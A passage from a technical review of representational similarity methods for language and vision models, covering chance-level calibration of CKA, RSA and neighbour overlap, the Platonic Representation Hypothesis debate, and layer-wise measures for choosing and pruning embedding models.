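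Step 4 recomputes the maximum because calibrating each layer pair separately doesn't correct for searching across many pairs. At a 5% level, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would exceed their own thresholds, and taking the maximum would select one of them. In simulations with up to 128 unrelated layers per model, the maximum kept growing with depth after pair-by-pair calibration, but not after calibration of the maximum itself.

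Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. Shuffling is fast for CKA and neighbour overlap because each shuffle only relabels an existing table. For one pair of layers, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap on an old graphics card. Procrustes and CCA take longer because each shuffle needs a new matrix decomposition.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

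Chance levels became important in a debate about whether AI models are all learning the same thing. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained for different purposes and on different data, including images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their view, images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover the structure behind both.

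The paper gives several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these options, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also analyses an idealised model that learns to tell which things occur together. In such a model, the inner product of the vectors for a and b equals, up to a constant,

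log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, this quantity is the same for images and text, so both models learn the same geometry.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They measured similarity by how much an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in the other, and took the maximum over layer pairs. Better language models were more similar to the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, which is 16 times chance but far below 1, and they leave open whether this is strong alignment. They also acknowledge that images and text carry different information, and that their mathematical argument holds strictly only when both carry the same information.

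Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap over CKA as the paper's main evidence, partly because early attempts with CKA had shown only "a very weak trend".

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores, before and after calibration, with the capability ranking of the language models.

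| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because if two models have the same geometry, each input must also have the same neighbours in both. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern.

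The results for neighbour overlap are convincing because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers and models, so width can't produce the trend. The negative result for CKA is less secure. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on the global measures, so vision and language models share some overall geometry, but there is now weaker evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

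Even that evidence is weak, because the 204 pairs include only 12 language models from three families. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.45 across 12 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which is compatible with either no trend or a strong one.

The claim that models don't agree on local distances is based partly on CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. As in the four-point example, a kernel this narrow can make any two tables nearly identical, so the test may have had little chance of detecting agreement.

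Some objections to the Platonic hypothesis don't depend on calibration. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similar geometry can't establish what a model's internal states represent, let alone that they represent reality. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and similarity scores can't show which of these it represents. They argue that one must also know how the rest of the model uses the state. Their argument seems right and applies equally to neighbour overlap.

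### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum can hide real global convergence. The highest score may come from one pair of layers and the threshold from another. An invented example shows how:

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching layers, score | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Best-matching layers, chance level | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level of any layer pair | 0.20 | 0.30 |
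| Calibrated maximum | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Best-matching layers calibrated alone | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The calibrated maximum falls by almost half even though the best-matching layers become more alike. It falls because some other layer in the larger models has a higher effective dimension, which raises the threshold.

To test this, they computed the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four model families.

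| Family | Maximum, before calibration | Maximum, after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. Comparing fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, did not change the sign of the trend in calibrated CKA in any family.

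This objection is serious, but it doesn't establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues predicted in advance that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the trend on LLaMA-1. The trend reversed to −0.88 instead, so a mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation.

The results also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values and then scale each vector to length 1. With this method, the mid-depth trends for BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Clipping therefore reversed the trend even for neighbour overlap, whose result had held after calibration.

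The two studies also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is already zero for every layer pair, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06, as expected, but in the table from Gröger and colleagues, the correlation drops from 0.65 to −0.01. The formula for the chance level can't easily account for that drop, which needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

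*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also challenges the Aristotelian reading, by comparing minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the network with the shortest total length that connects every input, and the paper counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same calibration, this overlap still grew with model capability, but the growth flattened as the paper required shared links to match more closely in length. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the measure mostly reflects whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbour.

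Isola and Cheung, two of the original authors, used debiased CKA as their main measure in later work with Wang on generated text. Debiased CKA avoids the width problem, and fixing the layers in advance avoids the search. This combination is also a good choice for comparing language models, with neighbour overlap as a second measure.

### Limits of shuffling

A shuffle tests only whether two representations are completely unrelated, which is almost never true of two language models that read the same sentences. Even if text length is the only property they both encode, they will score well above the threshold.

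Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated, untrained networks with random weights, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. This is unlikely to hold for all inputs, since untrained networks can preserve similarities among their inputs. Finding out what training adds therefore requires comparing trained models with untrained ones.

Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Suppose 1,000 sentences come from 100 stories, ten from each. Sentences from the same story resemble each other, so there are fewer than 1,000 independent inputs, and an ordinary shuffle can set the threshold too low. Shuffling whole stories, with their sentences kept in order, fixes this. Shuffling sentences only within each story instead tests whether the models agree on anything beyond which story a sentence belongs to. Similarly, shuffling only among texts of equal length tests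 for agreement beyond length.

The calibrated score also depends on the significance level α. With 1,024 inputs, the shuffled scores barely vary, and Gröger and colleagues reached the same conclusions at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. With 20 inputs, the threshold for debiased CKA is about 0.13 at the 5% level and 0.18 at the 1% level, if the shuffled scores are roughly normal. A raw score of 0.15 becomes 0.03 at the 5% level and 0 at the 1% level. Replacing negative results with zero also hides how far the raw scores were below the threshold and biases averages over many pairs upwards. Publishing the raw score, the average shuffled score and the p-value with the calibrated score lets readers apply a different threshold.

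## Separating local from global agreement

Two models can agree on broad groups but not on the arrangement within them, or the reverse. Comparing a CKA score with a neighbour-overlap score can't show whether the models agree more locally or globally, because the two measures use different scales. Wu and Khosla propose a measure that covers everything from near neighbours to the full layout.

### Two opposite cases

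Wu and Khosla illustrate the problem with 20 simulated points in five classes. In the first case, two representations arrange the points within each class identically but put the classes in different places. In the second, the classes stay in place but the points within each class swap positions.

| | Agreement among near points | RSA over all points |
|---|---|---|
| Classes rearranged, insides the same | 1.00 | 0.14 |
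| Classes in place, insides shuffled | −0.16 | 0.93 |

Distances within classes barely affect RSA because so few pairs of points share a class. With five classes of four points each, only 30 of the 190 pairs do.

Something like the first case occurs in real models. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared transformers with Mamba models, which process text through a running summary instead of attention. One direction dominated the variance in the transformers, while variance was spread far more evenly in the Mamba models. Yet across 10,000 tokens of educational web text, layers at similar depths in the two kinds of model shared many of each token's ten nearest neighbours.

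Single tokens can easily have high overlap, though. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) explains that a small neighbourhood may contain only the same word in other contexts. If a word occurs 11 times in the sample and both models keep its occurrences together, the ten nearest neighbours of each occurrence are the other ten in both models. The overlap for that word is then 1, even if the models represent its contexts quite differently.

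### Neighbourhood-weighted RSA

An RSA score of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.5 between two lists of distances, whereas an overlap of 0.5 means half the neighbours are the same. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA (NW-RSA) uses a correlation at every scale and changes only how much each pair of inputs counts.

Like ordinary RSA, it starts from ranked distances. Let u(i, j) be the rank of the distance between inputs i and j in model A, v(i, j) the rank in model B, and W(i, j) the weight of the pair. Then

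NW-RSA = Σ W (u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ W (u − ū)² × Σ W (v − v̄)² )

where the sums run over all pairs, and ū and v̄ are the weighted averages of the ranks. The ranks stay the same when the weights change.

Wu and Khosla use two kinds of weight. The binary version gives a pair a weight of 1 if either input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. The graded version lets the weight fall smoothly with the distances D in the two models:

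W = √( exp(−D_A/τ) × exp(−D_B/τ) )

A small τ concentrates the weight on near pairs. When k covers every other input, or τ is very large, all pairs count equally and the result is ordinary RSA. The two simulated cases show that the score can rise or fall as k or τ increases, so local agreement is not necessarily lower than global agreement.

### Results on 16 models

The panel has eight BERT-type models (which read text in both directions), two versions of GPT-2, and six newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. The main inputs were 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections.

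| Neighbours per sentence | Share of the sentences | Average NW-RSA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | about 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 20% | about 0.31 |
| All | 100% | about 0.53 |

The score rose steadily as the neighbourhoods grew, and the graded weights gave the same pattern. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models share a broad layout but that the relative distances between nearby sentences are much less similar across models.

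### Two reasons for a low local score

The binary version's chance level changes with scale. This follows from the formula, and Wu and Khosla don't calibrate their scores. Suppose two models are unrelated and k is tiny. About half of the selected pairs are close in model A and at a random distance in model B, and the other half are the reverse. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the average rank in each model is 1/4 and the average product of the two ranks is about 0. The covariance is therefore −1/16 and the variance 5/48, so the chance correlation is −0.6, compared with about 0 for ordinary RSA.

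If chance is −0.6, a score of 0.10 is well above it. Rescaling the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1 gives 0.70/1.60, or 0.44. For 2,000 neighbours, the same idealised calculation puts chance at about −0.5 and the rescaled score at about 0.54, no lower than the global 0.53. Real distances are less regular, so finding the true chance levels would take a shuffle at each neighbourhood size. But the binary scores alone don't establish a large gap between local and global agreement. The same selection effect may also explain why the shuffled classes in the simulation scored −0.16 rather than about 0.

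The graded weights give better evidence. Each weight is a factor from model A times a factor from model B, so unrelated models stay uncorrelated and the chance level remains about 0. But a few pairs can determine the score. At the smallest setting, τ = 0.01, a pair at distance 0.02 in both models counts about 3,000 times as much as a pair at distance 0.10.

Correlation also tends to fall when the data cover a narrower range. Suppose distances in model A are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and model B gives the same distances plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.46. The correlation over all pairs is 0.53. Among the closest tenth of pairs in model A, it is only 0.06, although the errors are no larger there. So a low local score is good evidence that two models order near pairs differently, but it doesn't show that they disagree more about near distances than about far ones.

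### Sentences that share a linguistic property

Another way to test finer distinctions is to choose groups of similar sentences without using distances from either model being compared. Wu and Khosla had one language model write the sentences and another check them. Each of five classes has 150 anchor sentences, and each anchor comes with 50 others that share one property with it. They computed ordinary RSA within each group of 50.

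| What the 50 sentences share | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| The task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| The context they belong to | 0.46 |
| The relations described, but not the people or things involved | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Among the anchors, average agreement was 0.48. Models agree about as well on 50 ways of expressing one meaning, so their agreement doesn't depend on contrasts between very different topics. This result is compatible with a local gap, because sentences in the same linguistic class aren't necessarily near neighbours in the models.

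Agreement is lowest when grammatical form is fixed and the content words vary. One possible reason is that sentences in the other groups differ more in construction and length, and all the models encode those differences. If so, part of the agreement on ordinary text comes from the form of sentences rather than their content.

### Counterfactual RSA

High agreement between models' representations doesn't show which features of the text the agreement reflects. Counterfactual RSA tests one feature at a time by altering the text given to one model.

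1. Model A reads the original sentences, which gives the usual table of distances.
2. Model B reads the originals and an altered version of each.
3. For every two different sentences i and j, take the distance in model B between the original i and the altered j.
4. Correlate these distances with model A's, by rank.

If the alteration does not affect model B, the result equals ordinary RSA. A lower result means the measured agreement depended on something the alteration changed.

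Wu and Khosla altered 750 sentences in each of four ways. Swapping who did what ("The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president") hardly changed the score. Neither did reversing the order of two sentences or rearranging an embedded clause. Changes to logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody" with "A person", produced the fall from 0.43 to 0.18.

They suggest that the shared geometry here tracks logical interpretation as well as words. This is plausible, but changing the logical scope also replaces some words, whereas swapping roles and reversing sentences keep the same ones. Suppose both models place sentences close together if they contain "nobody". Model A is given two such sentences and places them close together. Model B is given the same first sentence but an altered second one that no longer contains "nobody", so it places them further apart. The score would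 fall even if neither model represented the logic.

Their results across layers count against a purely lexical explanation. The fall is smallest in the first layer, where individual words should matter most, and grows through the middle of the network. A more direct control would replace the same number of words without altering the logic, for example by changing "A person" to "Somebody".

Comparing model B's altered distances with its original ones would also help. If they correlate poorly, the drop in agreement between the models mostly reflects model B's sensitivity to the change and is weaker evidence of what the two models share.

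### Scrambled and meaningless text

Scrambling one model's sentences lowered agreement to 0.22, and replacing them with a shuffled list of only their content words lowered it to 0.21. So the models respond to more than which words are present, even though averaging over tokens discards their order.

In another experiment, both models read the same damaged text. Agreement was highest for natural sentences, and replacing a single noun, verb or adjective with an invented word left it at about 0.48. The larger changes had more effect:

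| Text given to both models | Average RSA |
|---|---|
| Real content words, shuffled | 0.38 |
| Sentences with invented content words | 0.34 |
| Invented words, shuffled | 0.31 |

The word lists scored 0.38 here, where both models read them, but 0.21 when only one model did. The two experiments used different sentences, but the contrast makes sense because two models can organise word lists fairly similarly while each represents a list differently from the sentence it came from.

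The models' RSA of 0.31 on invented words is well above chance, although the text has neither meaning nor sentence structure. The invented words matched the originals in length and letter patterns, so the agreement may come from spelling, word fragments and text length. An RSA of 0.5 on natural sentences is therefore weaker evidence of shared meaning than it would be if the RSA on invented words were near 0.

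### Checks with other measures

Wu and Khosla repeated most of these tests with orthogonal Procrustes and linear prediction. For the counterfactual test, they fitted the map from model B to model A on original text, then applied it to altered text without refitting.

| Finding under RSA | Procrustes and linear prediction |
|---|---|
| Near pairs agree less than all pairs | Not tested |
| Sentences with one grammatical form agree least | Same |
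| Sentences from one context agree almost as well as the anchors | Different: well below |
| Changes to logical scope matter most | Same |
| Scrambling matters more than paraphrasing | Same, with smaller falls |
| Natural sentences agree best | Same |

The study repeated its other analyses across layers, but it measured the local gap only at the second-to-last layer. Its main result, about near and distant pairs, therefore has no support from other layers.

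### Level and trend

Wu and Khosla find more global than local agreement, while Gröger and colleagues argue that models converge locally and not globally. These findings can both be true, because one concerns the level of agreement within pairs of models and the other its trend as models become more capable. The invented scores below satisfy both:

| | Less capable models | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
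| Local agreement | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Global agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Global agreement is higher in both columns, but only local agreement grows. Wu and Khosla make this point, and Gröger and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of CKA and neighbour overlap.

Huh and colleagues introduced a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, which can be adjusted from local to global by enlarging the neighbourhood and becomes ordinary CKA when it includes every input. They found a clearer trend with smaller neighbourhoods. After Gröger and colleagues calibrated this measure, it still correlated with capability at 0.87 for 10 neighbours and 0.84 for 100, compared with 0.45 for linear CKA. These correlations show how closely the scores track capability, but they don't measure how much two models agree.

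### Which neighbours, and in what order

The two studies also define local agreement differently. Unlike neighbour overlap, NW-RSA measures whether the models rank the close pairs in the same order, from closest to furthest.

Suppose six texts form three close pairs, with distances of 1, 2 and 3 in model A but 3, 2 and 1 in model B. All other distances are larger and have the same order in both models. Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. NW-RSA for k = 1 is −1 because the order of the three close pairs is reversed, while ordinary RSA is 0.99.

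Shi and colleagues prove that models can match on every set of neighbours without agreeing on the order of all distances. Soares and colleagues offer a separate measure for each kind of agreement. Their triplet index is 1 exactly when the neighbours match at every k, as they do in this example. Their quadruplet index compares distances between separate pairs, so it would detect the reversal. Both indices have a chance level of one half when ties are rare, whatever the number of inputs or dimensions.

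*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that earlier comparisons confused the distinction between local and global agreement with the distinction between which inputs are close and how close they are. For each neighbour that a vision model and a language model shared, it reduced the credit according to how much the neighbour's distance differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts the credit to 0.39, average agreement fell to 39% of its original level. A stricter rule automatically lowers agreement somewhat, but the trend with capability also flattened. Models may therefore increasingly agree on which inputs are close without agreeing on how close they are.

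Language models can also agree very well on fine distinctions. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, six language models read descriptions of images from one category at a time. They ordered the distances within a category almost identically, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.10 for near neighbours, but the studies differ in several ways. Image categories, unlike nearest neighbours, don't depend on the models' own distances, so selecting by category doesn't push the score below zero. The descriptions were also up to 500 words long, and the studies used different sets of models.

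### What could still change the result

Local agreement may depend a good deal on which layers are compared. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives an example in which layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at similar depths shared six of a text's ten nearest neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. Gröger and colleagues used the best-matching layers, so their local scores may come from parts of the models that Wu and Khosla did not examine.

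Both studies average over a text's tokens, so shared effects of text length may raise global agreement. Agreement was lower on another set of sentences, nearly all six words long. But this may be because such short sentences have less content for the models to represent, so a better test would compare longer sentences of equal length.

The two studies also do not share a chance correction, and one compares language models with each other while the other compares them with vision models. A direct test would apply NW-RSA with graded weights to language models of increasing capability, using several layers and shuffling the inputs at every value of τ. This would measure the level and the trend together.

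## Tracking layers with three measures on 31 models and 30 tasks

Jiang and colleagues' panel of 31 models is a useful test of two practices recommended earlier, running every model on the same inputs and reporting several measures. Twenty-five of the models are embedders, which are trained to turn a text into one vector for search or classification. Thirteen of these are encoder embedders, which read text in both directions, and 12 are decoder embedders, which are adapted from left-to-right language models. The other six are base language models. The 30 tasks come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which also provides scores for the embedders.

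All three measures compare layers within one model.

### The three measures

The first measure follows the main subspace, the set of directions in which the examples vary most. For each model-task pair, r is the smallest number of directions that explain 95% of the variance at the final layer. The study then takes the top r directions at every layer. Two such subspaces have r principal angles between them, and the distance is

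d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θᵣ²)

with the angles in radians. For example, suppose r is 2 and the main subspace is a flat plane. If the next layer tilts the plane by 30 degrees, the two planes still share one direction, so the angles are 0 and 0.52 and the distance is 0.52.

The distance between neighbouring layers is called the speed. Any three consecutive layers form a triangle with sides a, b and c, and the curvature at the middle layer is

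κ = 4 × area / (a × b × c)

Two steps of length 10 that end a distance of 20 from the start form a straight line, which has zero curvature. If they end a distance of 12 from the start, the curvature is 0.16.

The second measure, neighbour retention, is the Jaccard overlap between an example's 20 nearest neighbours at one layer and those at the next, calculated for up to 500 examples. With three neighbours instead of 20, an example whose neighbours change from B, C and D to B, C and E has a retention of 2/4, or 0.5.

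The third measure, graph agreement, compares each layer with the final one:

1. At each layer, link every example to its 30 nearest neighbours.
2. Keep only the shortest τ% of the links. The examples then fall into separate groups.
3. Do the same at the final layer, and compute the mutual information between the two groupings, which is how much an example's group at one layer reveals about its group at the other.
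4. Repeat for values of τ from 5 to 95, and take the area under the resulting curve.

For four texts A, B, C and D, the mutual information is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if both layers group them as AB and CD, and 0 if the earlier layer groups them as AC and BD instead.

### Where the path bends most sharply

The study found a clear difference between encoder and decoder embedders.

| Class | Models | Relative depth of the sharpest bend | Late retention minus early retention |
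|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedders | 12 | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Base language models | 6 | 0.78 | +0.121 |

Jiang and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that encoders do most of their processing in the middle layers, while left-to-right models accumulate information towards the final layers.

The values for individual models suggest another explanation. (This and the other reanalyses in this section are unpublished, and use the study's formulas and tables.) The 0.56 is an average of values from 0.08 to 0.99, and only three of the 13 encoders have their sharpest bend between 0.4 and 0.6. According to the developers' instructions, five of the encoders keep the state of a special first token, and the other eight average over all tokens. The two groups don't overlap:

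| Encoder embedders | Models | Sharpest bend | Range | Late minus early retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first token | 5 | 0.88 | 0.77–0.99 | +0.14 |
| Average over tokens | 8 | 0.35 | 0.08–0.67 | −0.06 |

Encoders that keep the first token look almost exactly like decoder embedders, most of which keep the last token. Encoders that keep the first token also differ from those that average all tokens among the five built on BERT-large. The three that keep the first token peak at 0.81 to 0.99, and the two that average peak at 0.08 and 0.67.

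A plausible explanation is that a special token has the same state in every text before any attention has run, so the first few layers have to create all the differences between examples. Neighbours change a lot in these layers and less in later ones. With averaging, the examples already differ at layer 0 because they contain different words.

Pooling probably isn't the whole explanation, because GritLM-7B, a decoder embedder, averages over tokens and still peaks at 0.87. But the table can't separate the effects of architecture and pooling. Rerunning the encoders with the other pooling rule would separate them.

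### Curvature and speed

Curvature depends on the size of the triangle as well as its shape. Halving the sides in the earlier example from 10, 10 and 12 to 5, 5 and 6 doubles the curvature to 0.32, although the path turns by the same angle. A model with slow layers therefore tends to have high curvature.

This relationship is very close in the published data. In all 25 embedders, mean curvature multiplied by mean speed lies between 1.58 and 1.69. An embedder's mean speed therefore predicts its mean curvature to within a few percent, and measuring curvature as well adds almost no information. The product varies more among the base models, reaching 2.11 in Falcon-7B.

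Jiang and colleagues report that embedders have higher curvature on classification tasks and higher speed on retrieval tasks. These two results are probably the same finding, and the effect is small, since the encoders' mean speed was 12.3 on classification and 12.7 on retrieval.

If the same relationship holds from layer to layer, the sharpest bend may only mark where the subspace moves least. That would explain why curvature peaks late in the same models whose neighbours settle late. Dividing out the triangle's size, for example by using the turning angle instead of the curvature, would give a measure of bending that doesn't depend on speed.

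### Choosing a model without labels

Jiang and colleagues reduced each measure to one score per model-task pair, without using any labels, and tested whether the scores rank the 25 embedders as MTEB does. The scores are:

- the subspace distance between layer 0 and the final layer
- the average neighbour retention over the last third of the layers
- the highest mutual information at each layer over all values of τ, averaged over the layers

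| Score | All 30 tasks | Classification | Retrieval | Other | Tasks with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace distance | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 28 |
| Neighbour retention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 26 |
| Graph agreement | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 23 |

These average rank correlations are high for scores that use no labels. Subspace distance had a positive correlation on every task, though only 0.12 on one set of duplicate questions.

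The study also compared the scores with the six base models' results on MMLU. The correlations were 0.64, 0.46 and 0.64, none of which is significant at the 5% level, since a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89. Both GPT-2 models scored 26% on MMLU and Falcon-7B scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the order of these three models is mostly noise.

The study doesn't control for class (encoder or decoder), size or family when it compares the 25 embedders. Decoder embedders are mostly much larger than encoder embedders and tend to do better on MTEB. If every decoder did better than every encoder, a score that only distinguished the two classes would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with MTEB performance.

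Such controls can change the ranking of measures. Holmström and colleagues correlated four measures of sharing between languages with how well 21 models transferred skills from English to other languages. The correlation was 0.90 for a neighbour-based measure and 0.84 for a measure that averages the correlations between matching columns. After controlling for model size, both were at 0.84. But when they shuffled the transfer scores only within model families, the neighbour-based measure was still significant (p = 0.014) and the other was not (p = 0.40), because it mostly distinguished one family from another.

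Depth is another possible confounder, particularly for neighbour retention. If two models make the same total change but one spreads it over four times as many layers, each layer of the deeper model changes fewer neighbours. GPT-2 has 12 layers and a late retention of 0.58, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a late retention of 0.78, although their MMLU scores are the same.

### Subspace distance and rank

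The strongest score may partly reflect the rank r. No principal angle can exceed a right angle, or π/2, so

d ≤ (π/2) × √r

(If r is more than half the model's width, the two subspaces must overlap, and the limit becomes (π/2) × √(width − r).) Unrelated subspaces come close to this limit. In 4,096 dimensions, the distance between two random subspaces is about 14 at rank 100 and 26 at rank 400. The study sets r separately for each model-task pair, so a model can score higher simply because its final layer spreads the examples over more directions.

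A rule based on variance can give very different ranks for different models. In Holmström and colleagues' study, capturing 98% of the variance took two directions in Qwen3-8B but 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. At those ranks, the largest possible distances would be about 2.2 and 39.

The base models may show the same effect. GPT-2's average distance was 4.71, for which a rank of 9 is enough, while GPT-2 XL's was 20.11, which requires a rank of at least 164. GPT-2's low score could mean that its subspace moved little, or that a few directions dominate its final layer.

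Pooling makes this worse. If a model's pooling keeps only a special first or last token, and layer 0 is the embedding layer, every example has the same vector at layer 0. The centred matrix is then all zeros and has no main subspace, so the software returns arbitrary directions, and the distance to the final layer depends mostly on rank and width. This probably affects more than half of the 25 embedders. Starting from layer 1 would avoid the problem.

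Rank could still be a good predictor on its own. *RankMe* (2022) found that the effective rank of a vision model's embeddings, computed without labels, predicts how well the model does on later tasks. Jiang and colleagues don't compare their scores with this simpler one, or with other methods that need only the final embedding, such as *FLARE* (2026), which estimates how much an embedding reduces uncertainty about the text.

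Two more correlations would settle how much the layers contribute. One is between r itself and the MTEB scores. The other is the original correlation, recomputed after dividing each distance by the expected distance between random subspaces of the same rank and width. If the correlation for r is also about 0.64 and the recomputed one is near zero, the score is measuring rank.

Rank may also explain the difference between task types. Distance grows with the square root of rank, so retrieval texts would need a rank only about 7% higher than classification texts to account for the encoders' higher speed on retrieval tasks.

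### The chance level of graph agreement

Raw mutual information can be high even when the links at two layers are unrelated. Suppose that at each layer, the links join 100 of 1,000 texts into 50 pairs and leave the other 900 unlinked. The mutual information is 6.77 if the pairs at the two layers are unrelated and 6.84 if they match perfectly.

The reason is that a text with no links forms a group of one, which identifies it completely. Layers with many isolated texts therefore score high whether or not their neighbours agree. This matters most at low τ, where few links remain, and the model-selection score is the maximum over all τ.

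Jiang and colleagues recognise that the upper limit of this measure varies between classes of model, and compare the measure's size only within a class. Comparing within a class doesn't correct for chance, but shuffling the examples at one layer and subtracting the resulting score would, as it does for the other measures.

### Removing layers

The study also tested whether the measures can identify layers a model can do without. For a given model and task, each rule ranked the layers, and the researchers skipped the highest-ranked ones without retraining the model.

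- The subspace rule removes layers with low speed and low curvature.
- The retention rule removes layers that keep the same neighbours.
- The graph rule removes layers whose groups already resemble the final layer's.

The test covered five models and three tasks, for 15 model-task pairs. The first three and last three layers stayed in place. The table gives the percentage change in the task score, with the mean followed by the median.

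| Rule | 5% of layers removed | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | −4.8 / −2.0 | −5.9 / −5.4 | −12.1 / −5.4 |
| Deepest unprotected layers | −6.7 / −1.9 | −14.8 / −8.7 | −13.1 / −8.7 |
| Subspace | −2.1 / −1.0 | −19.6 / −15.1 | −21.3 / −14.2 |
| Neighbour retention | −9.5 / −1.9 | −15.1 / −7.3 | −15.5 / −9.9 |
| Graph agreement | −5.1 / −0.2 | −2.4 / −1.3 | −6.1 / −3.3 |

Graph agreement did best at the two larger budgets. At 10%, removing random layers had the best mean, but graph agreement had the best median.

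The mean at 15% depends on two unusual cells. Removing layers by the graph rule raised LLM2Vec's score on a financial retrieval task by 41% and Mistral-7B's score on a sentence-similarity task by 42%. Gains this large suggest that the unpruned models scored poorly on these tasks, which makes percentage changes hard to interpret. Without these two cells, the graph rule's mean is −9.1%, worse than the −5.4% for random layers. The result at 20% is firmer, with the graph rule beating random removal in 12 of the 15 cells, compared with 10 at 15%.

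The layers closest to the end usually resemble the final layer most, so the graph rule often does the same thing as removing the deepest unprotected layers. At 15%, the two methods gave identical results in six cells. They differed most in the encoders. On the financial task, E5-large's score fell by 7% under the graph rule and by 87% when its deepest unprotected layers were removed.

The subspace rule may be weak because of how speed and curvature are related. It looks for layers where both are low, but these criteria conflict if slow layers tend to have high curvature.

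Neighbour retention helped to choose between models but not between layers within a model. Good models may have stable late layers even if some of those layers are indispensable. A layer can leave most neighbours in place and still write something that later layers depend on, such as the large constants whose removal ruined Llama-3.2-1B's predictions. The rule's description also refers to a layer's overlap with the previous layer, while its formula uses the overlap with the next one. The ranking could therefore be off by one layer, depending on how the code numbers them.

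Other work also suggests that similarity between layers is an unreliable guide to which ones matter. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) instead ranks layers by their effect on accuracy. With 22% of its layers removed this way, Llama-3-8B still scored above 75% on a commonsense test where pruning by cosine similarity had lowered accuracy more. When the target task isn't known, the ranking is sensitive to the examples used to compute it. *StructLens* (2026) compared five similarity measures for pruning and found that the best one was consistent within a model family. Jiang and colleagues tested only five models, so they can't tell whether graph agreement works well for models in general or mainly for the encoders they chose.

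### Middle layers and final layers

Two of the three measures use the final layer as a reference. It sets the rank for the subspaces and is the target for graph agreement. This makes less sense for base models than for embedders, whose developers train the final layer to produce the embedding.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the output of every layer on 32 MTEB tasks, using models that included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the final one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement somewhat, but probably not by as much as 16%.

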